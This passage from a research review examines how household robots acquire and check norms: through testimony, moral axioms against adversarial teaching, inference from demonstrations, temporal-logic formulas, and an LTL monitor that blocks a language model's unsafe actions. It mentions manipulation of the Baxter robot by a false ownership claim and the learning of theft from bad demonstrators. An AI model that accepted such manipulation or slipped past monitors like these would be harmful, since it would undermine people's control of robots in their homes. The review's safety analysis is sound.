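A more basic difficulty with using the theory for household rules is that it is meant to discover what a group of people believe, whether or not they are right. The researchers warn against using it to guide a robot's actions without moral safeguards. Its requirement that nobody can cancel out anybody else makes sense for surveying the people on an island, but in a private house, the person whose room it is should arguably be able to overrule a visitor completely.

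Ignoring the order of statements is also wrong when an owner changes their mind. If the owner first forbids room 12 and later allows it, pooling treats the two statements as if they came from two witnesses who disagree. The calculus from the previous section handles this better because it gives precedence to a speaker's later statement.

Another weakness is that a speaker with less authority can override one with more by repeating an instruction. Suppose a parent forbids the room with a weight of 0.9, and a child says "You can go in" three times with a weight of 0.6 each time. The combined belief is 0.59 for Optional and 0.37 for Impermissible. The researchers suggest that a future version could count only each speaker's most recent statement, which would prevent this and let the owner change their mind.

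### Instructions that a robot should refuse

Pooling testimony can't protect a robot from a group of people who agree on something harmful. To address this, Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, give the system five moral principles that no testimony can change. They prohibit harming others, being unfair, restricting people's freedom and blocking their access to resources, and they make helping others an obligation.

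The system distinguishes what it knows from what it believes. It derives knowledge from the axioms and forms beliefs from testimony, and knowledge always takes precedence. Suppose people keep telling it that kicking a dog is good:

1. The system imagines a situation in which somebody kicks a dog.
2. Its knowledge base records that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming one.
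3. The situation therefore falls under the prohibition on harm.
4. The system concludes that kicking a dog is impermissible and ignores the testimony.

If no axiom applies, the system adopts whatever the evidence supports. This lets it learn arbitrary conventions, such as which hand to use for a greeting.

To test this, Olson and Forbus took descriptions of bad behaviour from studies of moral development. Some were moral offences, such as hitting a brother, and others broke conventions, such as eating with one's fingers. They reversed every evaluation to create an "Inverted World" in which people teach that all these things are obligatory. They trained the system on this material, once with the axioms and once without:

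| Test cases | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases judged correctly despite the teaching | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| of these, cases based on a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| of these, cases based on the duty to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Inverted conventions learned as taught | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The system missed one convention because it classed talking back to a teacher as harm. A good score on conventions matters for household robots because a ban on entering a particular room is a convention under these axioms, and a robot should accept it without requiring a moral reason.

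The test was somewhat favourable to the system. Where the original studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus used the label that fitted their axioms. They also added missing concepts to the knowledge base by hand. In a real home, the robot would have to recognise for itself that an action causes harm, and its knowledge base might lack the fact that mixing two cleaning products produces a toxic gas.

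The score on the duty to help is low because the logic, like the later calculus, passes prohibitions but not obligations down to more specific actions. The ban on harm therefore covers kicking, stealing and other harmful acts, but a duty to help doesn't imply that the robot must share its battery, call a doctor or take any other specific action. Olson and Forbus suggest splitting the duty into more specific ones, or having the system work out what would happen if it did nothing.

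The axioms would currently let the robot reject "Lock Anna in that room", provided it knows that locking someone in restricts their freedom. They can't block "You should not help someone that is injured", which Olson and Forbus give as an example of what their model misses. They probably wouldn't block "Never enter that room, even if someone is hurt in there" either.

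## Instruction compared with demonstration

A robot could also learn that room 12 is off limits without being told, by watching the people in the house and noticing that none of them goes in. Researchers call this learning from demonstration. It avoids many of the difficulties with spoken rules, since nobody has to phrase the rule and no parser has to interpret it. But people who obey a prohibition don't do anything visible, so the robot has to learn from what they don't do.

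### What twenty trips without an entry show

Suppose that people who are under no rule enter room 12 on 10% of their trips down the hallway. Before it has watched anybody, the robot assumes a 5% chance that there is a rule against going in. To keep things simple, people who have the rule always obey it. After n trips without an entry, Bayes' rule gives:

```
P(rule) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ)
```

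Twenty trips raise the probability from 5% to about 30%. It passes 50% on the 28th trip and reaches 95% on the 56th. The waiting time depends heavily on how often people would otherwise go in:

| Trips with an entry if there is no rule | P(rule) after 20 trips without an entry | Trips needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 9 |
| 10% | 30% | 56 |
| 1% | 6% | 586 |

A robot could therefore learn a ban on using the kitchen fairly quickly, but it could not as quickly learn a ban on opening a store cupboard that people rarely open anyway. People also break rules. If people who have the rule still enter on 1% of trips, 56 trips without an entry raise the probability that the rule exists to 92%, and a single entry after that lowers it to 52%.

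These figures still overstate what the robot can learn by watching, because they leave out every explanation except a rule. The door might be locked, or the room might be cold and empty. If the robot considered a locked door as likely as a rule at the start, it would still do so after a thousand trips, since both predict that nobody goes in, and the probability of a rule could never rise above 50%. Watching can establish that people avoid the room, which is at most a descriptive norm.

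Demonstration can also mislead the robot. A person who tells a robot "Never enter that room" may enter it freely, because the rule applies only to the robot. A robot that learned from that person's behaviour would conclude that it may enter too.

### Ruling out the routes nobody took

The evidence is stronger when people go out of their way. If the quickest route to the front door leads through room 12 and everybody walks round it, the detour needs an explanation. Scobee and Sastry (2019) base a method on this idea in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning normally uses behaviour to infer a reward function, a score for situations and actions that would make the behaviour sensible. Scobee and Sastry assume that the software is given the reward function, for example a preference for short routes, and look for the constraints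 that would explain why people don't follow it.

They take the probability of a route to be proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so better routes are more likely but people don't always choose the best one. A constraint removes some routes and leaves the others to share the probability. The demonstrated routes therefore gain most when the constraint removes routes that people would otherwise have been likely to take. The objective is:

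```
choose C to maximise   P(routes that C removes)
provided that          C removes no route that anybody demonstrated
```

In an invented example, there are three ways from the kitchen to the front door, and everybody the robot watches takes the corridor:

| Route | Probability with no constraints | Can the software ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| through room 12 | 60% | yes |
| through the corridor | 30% | no, because people used it |
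| through the garden | 10% | yes |

Banning room 12 removes the most probability, so the software adds that constraint first. The probability of the corridor route rises from 30% to 75%. Banning the garden as well would raise it to 100%, and in general the objective is highest when the software bans everything that nobody did. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time and stop when the fit between predicted and observed routes no longer improves by more than a threshold, which they set at 0.1. They measure the fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. In the example, banning the garden improves the fit by 0.29, so the software would add that ban too, even if people avoided the garden only because they didn't feel like going outside.

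This measure depends on the proportion of trips that take each route, not on the number of trips, so one walk down the corridor would produce the same two bans as a hundred. As a result, false constraints are more common in Scobee and Sastry's simulations when there are few demonstrations. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same objective. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that penalizes larger constraint sets, which would prevent the ban on the garden if the penalty were large enough.

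Scobee and Sastry also tried their method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The software had learned from earlier walks how people cross the same space when it is empty. It inferred that something was in the middle of the floor, but it marked only some of the obstacle's squares and added three constraints where there was no obstacle. In a simulated grid, the method missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so agents would hardly ever have made that move even without the ban. This ban therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table of trips.

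The method doesn't distinguish an obstacle from a prohibition. Scobee and Sastry define a constraint as behaviour that is "infeasible or prohibited", giving the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. A household robot needs to know which kind of constraint it has found. It can drive through once somebody clears away an obstacle, but a rule against entering room 12 still holds even when the door is unlocked.

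### Scoring whole formulas

A list of places and actions to avoid can't express "not until I've knocked". Other researchers therefore infer temporal formulas. Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, a paper from 2018, do this for tasks such as setting a dinner table. Every candidate formula is a combination of three kinds of clause, shown here with invented details:

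| Clause | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always | G ¬collision | the arm never hits anything |
| eventually | F placed(fork) | the fork ends up on the table |
| order | ¬placed(bowl) U placed(plate) | the bowl has to wait for the plate |

The software looks for formulas with a high posterior probability, which is proportional to P(formula) × P(demonstrations | formula). The second factor is hard to calculate because it depends on how people behave when a rule doesn't apply to them. The extended version of the work, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), instead assumes that if a clause isn't in the formula, a demonstration is equally likely to satisfy it or not. Each demonstration that satisfies the clause therefore doubles the odds in its favour.

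This in effect assumes that people without a rule would break it half the time, as in the top row of the table of trips. Nine demonstrations would then raise the probability of G ¬in(room12) from a prior of 5% to 95%, however rarely people without the rule would have entered the room. The assumption is defensible for deliberate lessons, because a teacher chooses what to show. But in recordings of ordinary household life, it would produce many accidental rules, such as one against touching the piano, since nobody touched it on those nine trips either.

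Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the inferred and the true specification, both in a synthetic test and in setting a real table. But they supplied the basic propositions, a way to read them from the sensors and the list of candidate clauses, so the software only had to work out which clauses applied. The extended version also accepts demonstrations labelled as unacceptable. These would help a great deal with prohibitions, since one such recording of somebody entering room 12 shows that a trip into that room can be unacceptable, which no number of acceptable trips can show.

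Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, do without a fixed list of clauses. Their software searches formulas of the form G φ, where φ can be any LTL formula, and tries to keep two numbers low:

```
cost of the demonstrated behaviour − cost of random behaviour
number of symbols in the formula
```

The cost is the smallest number of moments one must delete from a run for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later moments counting for less. If somebody spends three moments in room 12, the cost under G ¬in(room12) is a little under three. Subtracting the cost of random behaviour excludes empty rules. Every run, including a random one, satisfies "always, either it is raining or it isn't", so the difference is zero. A ban on a room that a random walker would often enter scores much better than a ban on one it would rarely reach.

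One of their tests separates what happened from what the demonstrator was trying to do. The demonstrator follows the rule "always be in the good state", but each attempt to get there has only a 1% chance of success. When the software scored formulas by the states the demonstrator visited, it found this rule in two of 20 runs, and in the other 18 it chose a formula that nothing could satisfy. When it scored them by the actions the demonstrator chose, it found the rule in all 20. This would help a robot that watches somebody repeatedly carry the cat out of room 12, because the person's actions suggest a rule that the cat should stay out, even though its continual presence looks like evidence against one.

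In the other test, a cleaning robot follows a rule to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. The search never recovered that rule and instead found "the room is always clean" in every run, although the room was never clean during the demonstrations. This is possible because the method assumes that the robot acts randomly after the recording stops, and even random actions would soon clean a room with little dirt left. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formula describes the behaviour better than the original. That is reasonable for a cleaning robot, but the result shows how learning from demonstrations can replace a rule about means with one about ends. For example, a robot that learned "keep the baby asleep" from people who stay out of the nursery might decide that it could go in quietly.

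The search took about nine hours for a world with 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it "certainly intractable" for much larger worlds, and a household has far more than 77 states.

### Whether a reward can carry a norm

Stuart Russell and colleagues had suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines to pick up human values, including ethical ones. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that inferred rewards aren't enough for norms. Their central argument concerns memory. It uses an abstract world with three states, which could be the kitchen, the corridor and room 12. Two norms apply:

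- after leaving the kitchen, go into the corridor and then into room 12;
- after leaving room 12, go into the corridor and then not back into room 12.

In the corridor, the right move depends on where the robot has just been. If the robot's reward depends only on its present state, its action and the next state, then some policy with one fixed action for each state is provably optimal. Such a policy always sends the robot the same way out of the corridor, so the robot breaks a norm on half of its visits. Choosing at random does no better on average. No reward of this form can therefore reproduce the behaviour, however many demonstrations the robot watches.

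This argument does not apply to the running example, because a large penalty for being in room 12 expresses G ¬in(room12) without any memory. It applies once the rule has an exception that depends on the past, such as "unless I've called you" or "not before knocking".

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* that designers could add the missing information to the robot's state only if they knew which part of the past matters, which is nearly the same as knowing the norm already. For example, they would have to know to replace "in the corridor" with "in the corridor, coming from the kitchen". Recording everything doesn't work either, because the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from one occasion to the next. Kasenberg and colleagues agree that software could instead add the right memory while it learns,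 but point out that inferring a temporal formula does exactly that, since the automaton for checking the formula stores just the history the formula needs.

They support the argument with a simulated care robot that should give care only while the patient consents. The patient occasionally signals consent or withdraws it, so the robot has to remember the latest signal. Inverse reinforcement learning received 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, but the state contained only the current signal, if any, and whether the robot had just given care. In all 500 trials, the learned behaviour was wrong on 30% to 70% of the steps. A robot that ignored consent and always gave care would be wrong about half the time.

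This confirms the theorem more than it compares two methods. The researchers chose a state without the memory that the task requires, and they never showed their own method recovering the consent rule, which they say would take a long time because the formula is so complex. They did test their method in the opposite situation, where the demonstrator had no norm and pursued random rewards in a four-by-four grid. In many of the 50 trials, the inferred formulas led to nearly as much reward as the demonstrator earned.

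The objection applies to rewards without memory, not to learning from behaviour in general. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) adapts a form of inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how probable a history-dependent specification is, and reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of a demonstration.

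Arnold and colleagues raise other objections that extra memory wouldn't fix. One is that demonstrators may behave badly. In their example, a shop sells a trinket for $30 that is worth $60 to the agent, and an agent caught stealing loses the equivalent of $100. Buying the trinket gains the agent $30. Stealing it gains, on average, $60 minus $100 times the probability of being caught, so stealing is the better choice whenever that probability is below 30%. A robot that learned from such agents would learn to steal. They acknowledge that any learning by observation has this problem, and a robot that inferred formulas from thieves would do no better. They claim only that a robot with explicit norms is easier to correct, since somebody can find the bad rule and replace it.

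Another objection to learning from demonstration is that a robot can only learn from the situations it sees, while much of the point of a norm is that nobody has to try the forbidden thing first. The robot also can't learn just by watching people why they act as they do. Calling a nurse and holding a patient's hand look like different behaviours but may follow the same norm. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* proposes a hybrid in which explicit norms restrict what the robot may do and reinforcement learning finds the best behaviour within those limits. The norms could come from instructions, observation or both.

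### "No Baxter, that's mine!"

The robot that Tan and colleagues built learns from instructions and from examples, though its examples are spoken corrections and not demonstrations. In their video, somebody has asked a Baxter robot to clear a workspace, and it is about to throw away a red object when the owner says, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The software extracts three things from this:

- an ownership claim, that the object belongs to the speaker;
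- an object-specific permission, that the robot must not throw this object away;
- a norm, that the robot must not throw away the speaker's things.

The robot can learn the norm because the reprimand includes a reason. "No, Baxter!" alone would have protected only one object. Because the owner adds "that's mine", the robot guesses from the appearance of the other red objects that they belong to the same person, and leaves them alone too. Later a second man asks the robot to throw away one of the owner's objects, and it refuses. When he claims the object as his own and asks again, the robot throws it away. The video presents this as flexible behaviour, but it also shows that anyone can remove an object's protection by lying about who owns it.

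Four algorithms update the rules, depending on what the person says:

| The person | Example | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| forbids an action on one object | "Don't throw this wallet away" | starts with a ban on everything and adds conditions, so that the ban still covers the wallet but as few allowed objects as possible |
| allows an action on one object | "You can throw that can away" | finds the rules that forbid it and cuts out a part that contains the can but as few forbidden objects as possible |
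| states a general prohibition | "Don't touch dirty things" | adds conditions if the rule would cover objects that the robot may touch, then stores it |
| states a general permission | "You can throw away red things" | narrows the permission to leave out forbidden objects, then subtracts it from the stored rules |

Another scene in the video shows why the robot needs examples of both forbidden and permitted actions. A person forbids it to pick up three blocks, all of which have owners. These examples fit a ban on picking up any block as well as they fit a ban on picking up owned blocks. The person then allows it to pick up a block without an owner. From all four examples, the robot derives the rule about owned blocks and refuses to pick up the next owned block. A robot that only watches acceptable behaviour never gets examples of forbidden actions, so it has to estimate what people would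 have done without a rule.

The robot can also use its rules to infer ownership. If it already knows not to throw away owned objects, and somebody stops it from throwing away a cup, the cup probably has an owner. But the correction might instead mean that the robot's rules are wrong. Tan and colleagues use a rough test to choose between these explanations. If the current rules contradict more than 10% of the permissions people have given, the software looks for new rules. Otherwise, it keeps the rules and updates its estimates of who owns what.

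One experiment measured how well the software learns rules from examples in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three agents. Each agent owned five blocks, and the other five had no owner. The software had to discover three rules, which forbade the robot to throw away an owned block, pick up one of the second agent's blocks, or collect a red block.

The software received the correct permissions for all of the blocks, half of them or a quarter of them, and then had to predict the rest. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over 100 trials, with the F1 score for forbidden actions in brackets:

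| What the robot knows about ownership | All blocks | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain | 0.995 (0.995) | 0.945 (0.875) | 0.787 (0.523) |
| uncertain | 0.889 (0.840) | 0.842 (0.724) | 0.761 (0.519) |
| no learning, everything allowed | 0.583 (0) | 0.583 (0) | 0.583 (0) |

The baseline is 0.583 because most actions are allowed. A robot that forbids nothing is right about throwing away a quarter of the blocks, and about picking up and collecting roughly three quarters of them. With permissions for only five blocks, the learned rules improve on the baseline by about 0.2, but the F1 score shows that they handle forbidden actions badly. Tan and colleagues also read the learned rules and found that they generally meant the same as the real ones when the robot had at least half of the permissions and ownership was certain, but often meant something quite different when it had fewer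 examples or ownership was uncertain.

In a further test, the robot worked through all 20 blocks and received a correction after each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes whether collecting the blocks or throwing them away. Without learning, it would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away. Six mistakes are acceptable with coloured blocks, but not if each one means throwing away someone's belongings.

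A person could state the three rules in three short sentences, while permissions for every block and action would take 60. Tan and colleagues never compare instruction with examples for learning norms, so these counts don't establish that instruction is twenty times as efficient. They do compare learned rules with rules supplied at the start, but only on how well the robot predicts who owns what, and accuracy was nearly the same (0.897 and 0.896). They expect a mixture of examples and direct instruction to do better than examples alone, but don't test this. If somebody typed in the exact rules and the robot knew every owner, its predictions would be correct by construction, so a useful comparison would need the kind of instructions people actually give, which leave out some of the conditions.

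### Narrowing an instructed rule

Tan and colleagues expect instructions to leave out conditions. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" often means "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", and relies on context for the rest. But the same person almost never means "Don't touch anybody's stuff", because that would have been just as easy to say. They base this reasoning on Grice's maxims, which Olson and Forbus also use to interpret "may". The software may therefore make an instructed rule narrower than its wording, but never wider.

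Suppose Anna tells the robot, "Don't pick up my things", and it already has these permissions:

| Object | Owner | Place | Picking it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| laptop | Anna | desk | forbidden |
| notebook | Anna | desk | forbidden |
| mug | Anna | kitchen | allowed |

Taken literally, the new rule would forbid picking up the mug. The software looks for an extra condition that leaves the mug out, and might store this:

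```
forbid pickUp if ownedBy anna and inArea desk
```

This could well be what Anna meant, but it also allows the robot to pick up her phone in the hallway and her passport on the stairs. The algorithm scores a narrower rule only by how many allowed objects it still forbids, so it doesn't favour the condition that removes the least protection. A condition on colour would get the same score if it left out the mug. If no condition brings the score below a threshold, the published algorithm doesn't store the rule.

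The system already keeps object-specific permissions as exceptions to general rules, so it has a less drastic option. It could store Anna's rule as she stated it and treat the mug as an exception, at least until several allowed objects had something in common. Under the calculus that Olson and colleagues proposed for conflicting instructions, Anna's later statement would take precedence, and the robot would leave the mug alone too. That is safer if she has changed her mind. If she only forgot to mention the mug, she has to tell the robot again that it may wash it.

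"Never enter that room" leaves less room for this kind of narrowing because it names a single place. But the speaker probably left out conditions here too, and examples could supply them. If the speaker calls the robot into room 12 three times to carry laundry, the robot might infer an exception for laundry. For a prohibition, it would do better to ask whether that exception exists, because answering takes the speaker a few seconds and a wrong guess sends the robot into the room.

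In the test with 20 blocks, the software assumed that any prediction nobody corrected was right and saved it as a new example. This was safe in the simulation because the robot received a correction after every mistake. In a real home, people are often out. Each time the robot picked up one of Anna's things while nobody was there, the software would save a permission that she never gave, and could later use it to narrow her rule. The system would have to record whether a person gave each permission or the software inferred it because nobody objected, and let only the permissions that people gave weaken a prohibition.

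## Checking the translation, and formulas against rules left in words

When a user tells Kasenberg and colleagues' shopping robot "You must not leave the store," the robot answers "Okay." A household robot could give the same answer to "Never enter that room" whether it stored the right formula, one about the wrong room, or one that expires at midnight. The speaker can't tell from the answer which formula it stored, and may not find out for weeks. They need a way to check the stored rule without reading temporal logic, which most speakers can't do.

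### Reading the rule back

The obvious way to check a translation is to turn the formula back into English. Kasenberg and colleagues' robot does this when the user asks "What rules do you follow?" After being forbidden to leave the store, it lists three rules: it must not leave with anything it hasn't bought, it must leave while holding everything, and it must not leave. A listener can notice that the last two conflict, although the robot doesn't mention it.

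A read-back is only useful if the software generates it from the stored formula. If the robot repeats the speaker's own sentence, it will sound right even if the stored formula is wrong. Yang and colleagues' safety chip, which blocks actions that would break a rule, has a similar weakness. When the chip blocks an action, GPT-4 writes an explanation from a prompt that contains the original English rules and the facts that changed, but not the formulas. If a rule had been translated backwards, GPT-4 would have to justify the block with an English rule that doesn't require it. The explanations go to the robot's planner, but a user who read them would have no better chance of spotting the mistake.

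Even an honest read-back can hide a difference, because English is vague in the places where the formulas are precise. Describing a concrete case often works better:

| Stored formula | Read-back | A case worked out from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬in(room12) | "I must never be in room 12" | "I'm in room 12 now, so I've already broken the rule" |
| G(¬in(room12) → X ¬in(room12)) | "I must never go into room 12" | "I'm in room 12 now, and I may stay" |
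| ¬in(room12) U call | "I must stay out of room 12 until you call" | "If you never call, I'll have broken the rule" |
| ¬in(room12) W call | "I must stay out of room 12 until you call" | "If you never call, I'll have kept the rule" |

The last two read-backs are identical, and few people would notice the difference between the first two, but the differences in the right-hand column are easy to see. Neither the read-backs nor that column helps if the robot has the wrong room, since "room 12" is a label on its map that the speaker may never have seen. To check the room, the robot would have to drive to the door and ask if it is the right one.

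Kasenberg and colleagues' robot also answers questions about its behaviour. A user can ask why it did not leave the store while holding everything. The robot replies that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. If the user asks how, it describes picking up both items, paying for the watch and walking out. If the user asks why that would be worse, it says that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. The user learns from these answers how the robot ranks its rules, which a list of the rules doesn't show.

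Questions that begin with "Suppose" let the user test a rule change before making it. In the sample dialogue, the user says "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything." The robot plans again without that rule and reports that it would have left, breaking nothing. These questions can change the rules but not the circumstances. The owner of room 12 could ask what the robot would do without the ban, but not what it would do if the room were on fire, though the second question is more likely to reveal a missing exception.

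### Translators that ask

All of this works only if the speaker thinks of the right question. Kasenberg and colleagues' robot asks no questions of its own, and they leave clarification to future work. *From Words to Safety* tells its language model to ask when an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another, and *ClarifySTL* (2026) uses an interactive agent to clarify requirements before translating them. It is hard to know when to ask. If a robot queries every instruction, people will soon get annoyed and say yes to everything.

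One approach is to keep several translations. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) outputs a scored set of candidate formulas instead of choosing one reading during parsing. Software could then search for a situation in which the top candidates give different results and ask about it. For the first two formulas in the table, that situation is the robot already being inside, and the robot could ask, "I'm in there now. Should I come out?" The speaker can answer without knowing there are two formulas. If the candidates differ only in situations that can't arise in this house, the robot needn't ask.

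Another approach attaches a statistical guarantee to the decision. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) builds a formula by having a language model answer a series of small questions. Conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to determine how uncertain the model is at each step. If the uncertainty is too high, a second model tries the step, and if that doesn't resolve it, the system asks the user. The user is asked about the exact step that caused the trouble, but may not be able to answer, because that step may involve choosing a temporal operator.

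Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, leave the translator alone and add a layer that accepts or withholds its output. The layer combines two warning signs:

- GPT-5.2 translates the formula back into English, and GPT-5.4 judges how well the result matches the original sentence.
- The translator repeats the translation five times, and software checks how many of the results are logically equivalent.

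The first of these is a read-back in which a language model replaces the speaker, and it worked poorly for signal temporal logic. Given one wrong and one correct translation, it rated the wrong one as more suspicious 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between repeated translations scored 66%, and the average of the two signals scored 71%. Agreement by itself is a weak sign of correctness, because 37.5% of the translations were still wrong when the repeats agreed. The signals did much better on a logic for spatial tasks with a translator trained for it, where their average scored 92%.

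A speaker should be better than GPT-5.4 at checking a translation, because the speaker knows what they meant and the model has only the sentence. In the benchmark, 114 instructions each appear with conflicting reference formulas, and comparing the formulas with the sentence can't determine which one is right.

To set the cut-off, the layer needs sentences that someone has already paired with the correct formula. With 600 of these and an error limit of 10%, it chooses the most permissive cut-off that accepts no more than 59 wrong formulas, since (59 + 1) / (600 + 1) is just under 10%. On average, the chance that the next sentence produces a formula that is both wrong and accepted is then at most 10%.

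The 10% limit counts every sentence, including those for which the system withholds the formula, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher. For signal temporal logic, the system accepted 34.7% of translations at this setting. If errors reached the 10% limit, about 29% of the accepted formulas would be wrong. Accepting every translation would still be worse, since GPT-5.2 got nearly half of them wrong. For LTL, GPT-5.2's error rate was between 50% and 65%, and the system withheld every formula. A much smaller model trained on this benchmark got only about 2% wrong, so some of GPT-5.2's mistakes may be departures from the benchmark's conventions rather than real misunderstandings.

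The guarantee also assumes that new sentences come from the same source as the calibration sentences. A family with a new robot has no calibration sentences, so the manufacturer would have to use other people's. Wang, Luo and colleagues add a filter that rejects unusual instructions before translation. When they calibrated on one level of difficulty and tested on another, the filter reduced accepted errors in five of six combinations. The filter can't detect when a family gives ordinary words its own meanings.

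### Whether people can check a formula

Yang and colleagues rely on people who know LTL to check each formula before the robot uses it. They argue that verifying a formula is easier than writing one, even for experts, and cite *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) as evidence.

Greenman and colleagues began their study after a talk on LTL in robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years, Greenman's team asked students and researchers to paraphrase formulas in English, write formulas for English sentences, and decide whether a given sequence of states satisfies a formula. The table shows how many answers were wrong in the first two tasks.

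| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Reading was easier than writing for every group, which gives the claim some support. But no participant had to judge whether a sentence and a formula matched, which is what checking involves. Checking could also be easier than writing LTL and still be too hard to rely on, since the researchers, all of whom had seen LTL before, misread about one formula in seven.

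The particular mistakes matter more than the rates, because several of them would hide an error in the translation. Applied to the running example, they look like this:

- *Reading U as W.* Half of the 2021 students, nine of the eleven in 2022 and two of the researchers forgot that strong until requires its second part to happen. They would approve ¬in(room12) U call for a speaker who never promised to call.
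- *Supplying a missing "always".* People reading a formula added an unwritten G more often than they overlooked a written one. Someone who does this would approve ¬in(room12), which covers only the first moment, as a translation of "never".
- *Reading too much into "until".* Some participants thought that the first condition must stop as soon as the second begins. They would take ¬in(room12) U call to mean that the robot has to be in the room when the call comes.

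A translator is likely to make the first of these mistakes too. Confusion between until, weak until and a related operator accounted for 28% of the undetected errors that Quansah and Bonnah examined. A checker who shares the translator's misconception will not catch the resulting error.

A more direct test of checking had worse results. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people sets of signal temporal logic constraints for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants judged whether the constraints would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve specifications, so they did worse on the invalid ones, which a safety check is meant to catch. Familiarity with formal methods significantly affected accuracy, but Siu and colleagues conclude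 that their data don't support the belief that people can use such specifications to validate a system.

Siu and colleagues gave participants a harder task than checking one household rule, since they had to work out what several constraints would do together. G ¬in(room12) is about as easy as a formula can be. The version of the knocking rule that starts again after every visit is closer to what the study tested, because it has a nested until and two uses of X.

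People who know LTL can publish such an error even in a two-line example, as Yang and colleagues' appendix shows. Its formula for "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" has the two actions the wrong way round. The next example, "pick up A before going to B", has the right form, ¬agent_at(B) W is_grabbed(A), so the mistake is a slip rather than an unusual convention of the paper.

Greenman and colleagues suspect that participants would have avoided some misreadings if they had also had to give one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't. Individual sequences seem to be easier to judge. Among the researchers' 116 answers about whether a sequence satisfied a formula, only four showed a misconception. With a household robot, software can evaluate the formula, so the speaker only has to say whether the outcome is the one they want, as in the right-hand column of the first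 table. The bias towards approval that Siu and colleagues reported could affect those answers too, so it would be safer for the robot to ask "Should I come out or stay?" than "I'll stay, is that right?"

Newcomb and Ochoa suggest a middle option for software developers. The language models in their study explained each formula and the assumptions behind it, so a developer could check the interpretation as well as the notation. An explanation can expose a wrong assumption about what the requirement means. But the same model wrote both the formula and the explanation, and the explanation may describe the intended formula even if the written one is different.

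### A monitor that blocks actions

The safety chip, from 2023, is an early attempt to combine a language model with formal rules for a household robot. Yang and colleagues convert all the formulas into a single automaton, a diagram of states with arrows between them. For ¬in(room12) W call, it would have three states:

- *waiting*, the starting state, in which no call has come;
- *free*, which the automaton enters when the speaker calls and then never leaves;
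- *broken*, which it enters if the robot goes in while still waiting, and which also has no way out.

The automaton records the only part of the past that matters, namely whether there has been a call. The robot then works as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes one action, such as "walk to room 12".
2. The monitor works out which facts the action would change and follows the matching arrow.
3. If the new state is one from which the robot can no longer satisfy the rules, the monitor blocks the action.
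4. GPT-4 receives an explanation of the problem and proposes something else.
5. When GPT-4 wants to stop, the monitor checks that no duty is outstanding.

Step 4 is there because a model that only hears "no" tends to propose much the same action again.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, with one to five rules per task. In one setting, the rules covered only the order and number of visits to four rooms. The other setting added objects, with rules such as closing the fridge after opening it. LTL experts wrote all the rules. The success rate is the share of runs that achieved the goal, and the safety rate is again the share of runs that broke no rules.

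| System | Rooms: success | Rooms: safety | Objects: success | Objects: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| GPT-4, rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety chip, checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

With the rules in its prompt, GPT-4 finished every task but broke a rule in nearly half of them. The monitor prevented most of those violations even with unchecked formulas, but the success rate in the room tasks fell to 76% because some mistranslated rules blocked actions the robot needed to take. Checking the formulas reversed nearly all of that drop.

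The 100% in the bottom row confirms that blocking works, but the test conditions made that score almost certain for a monitor with the reference formulas. Yang and colleagues define a breach as entering a state that the automaton marks as invalid, so they use the same kind of device to block the robot and to detect breaches. The facts also came directly from the simulator, with no sensor errors. The test could not detect a formula that the experts had approved but that meant something different from the English.

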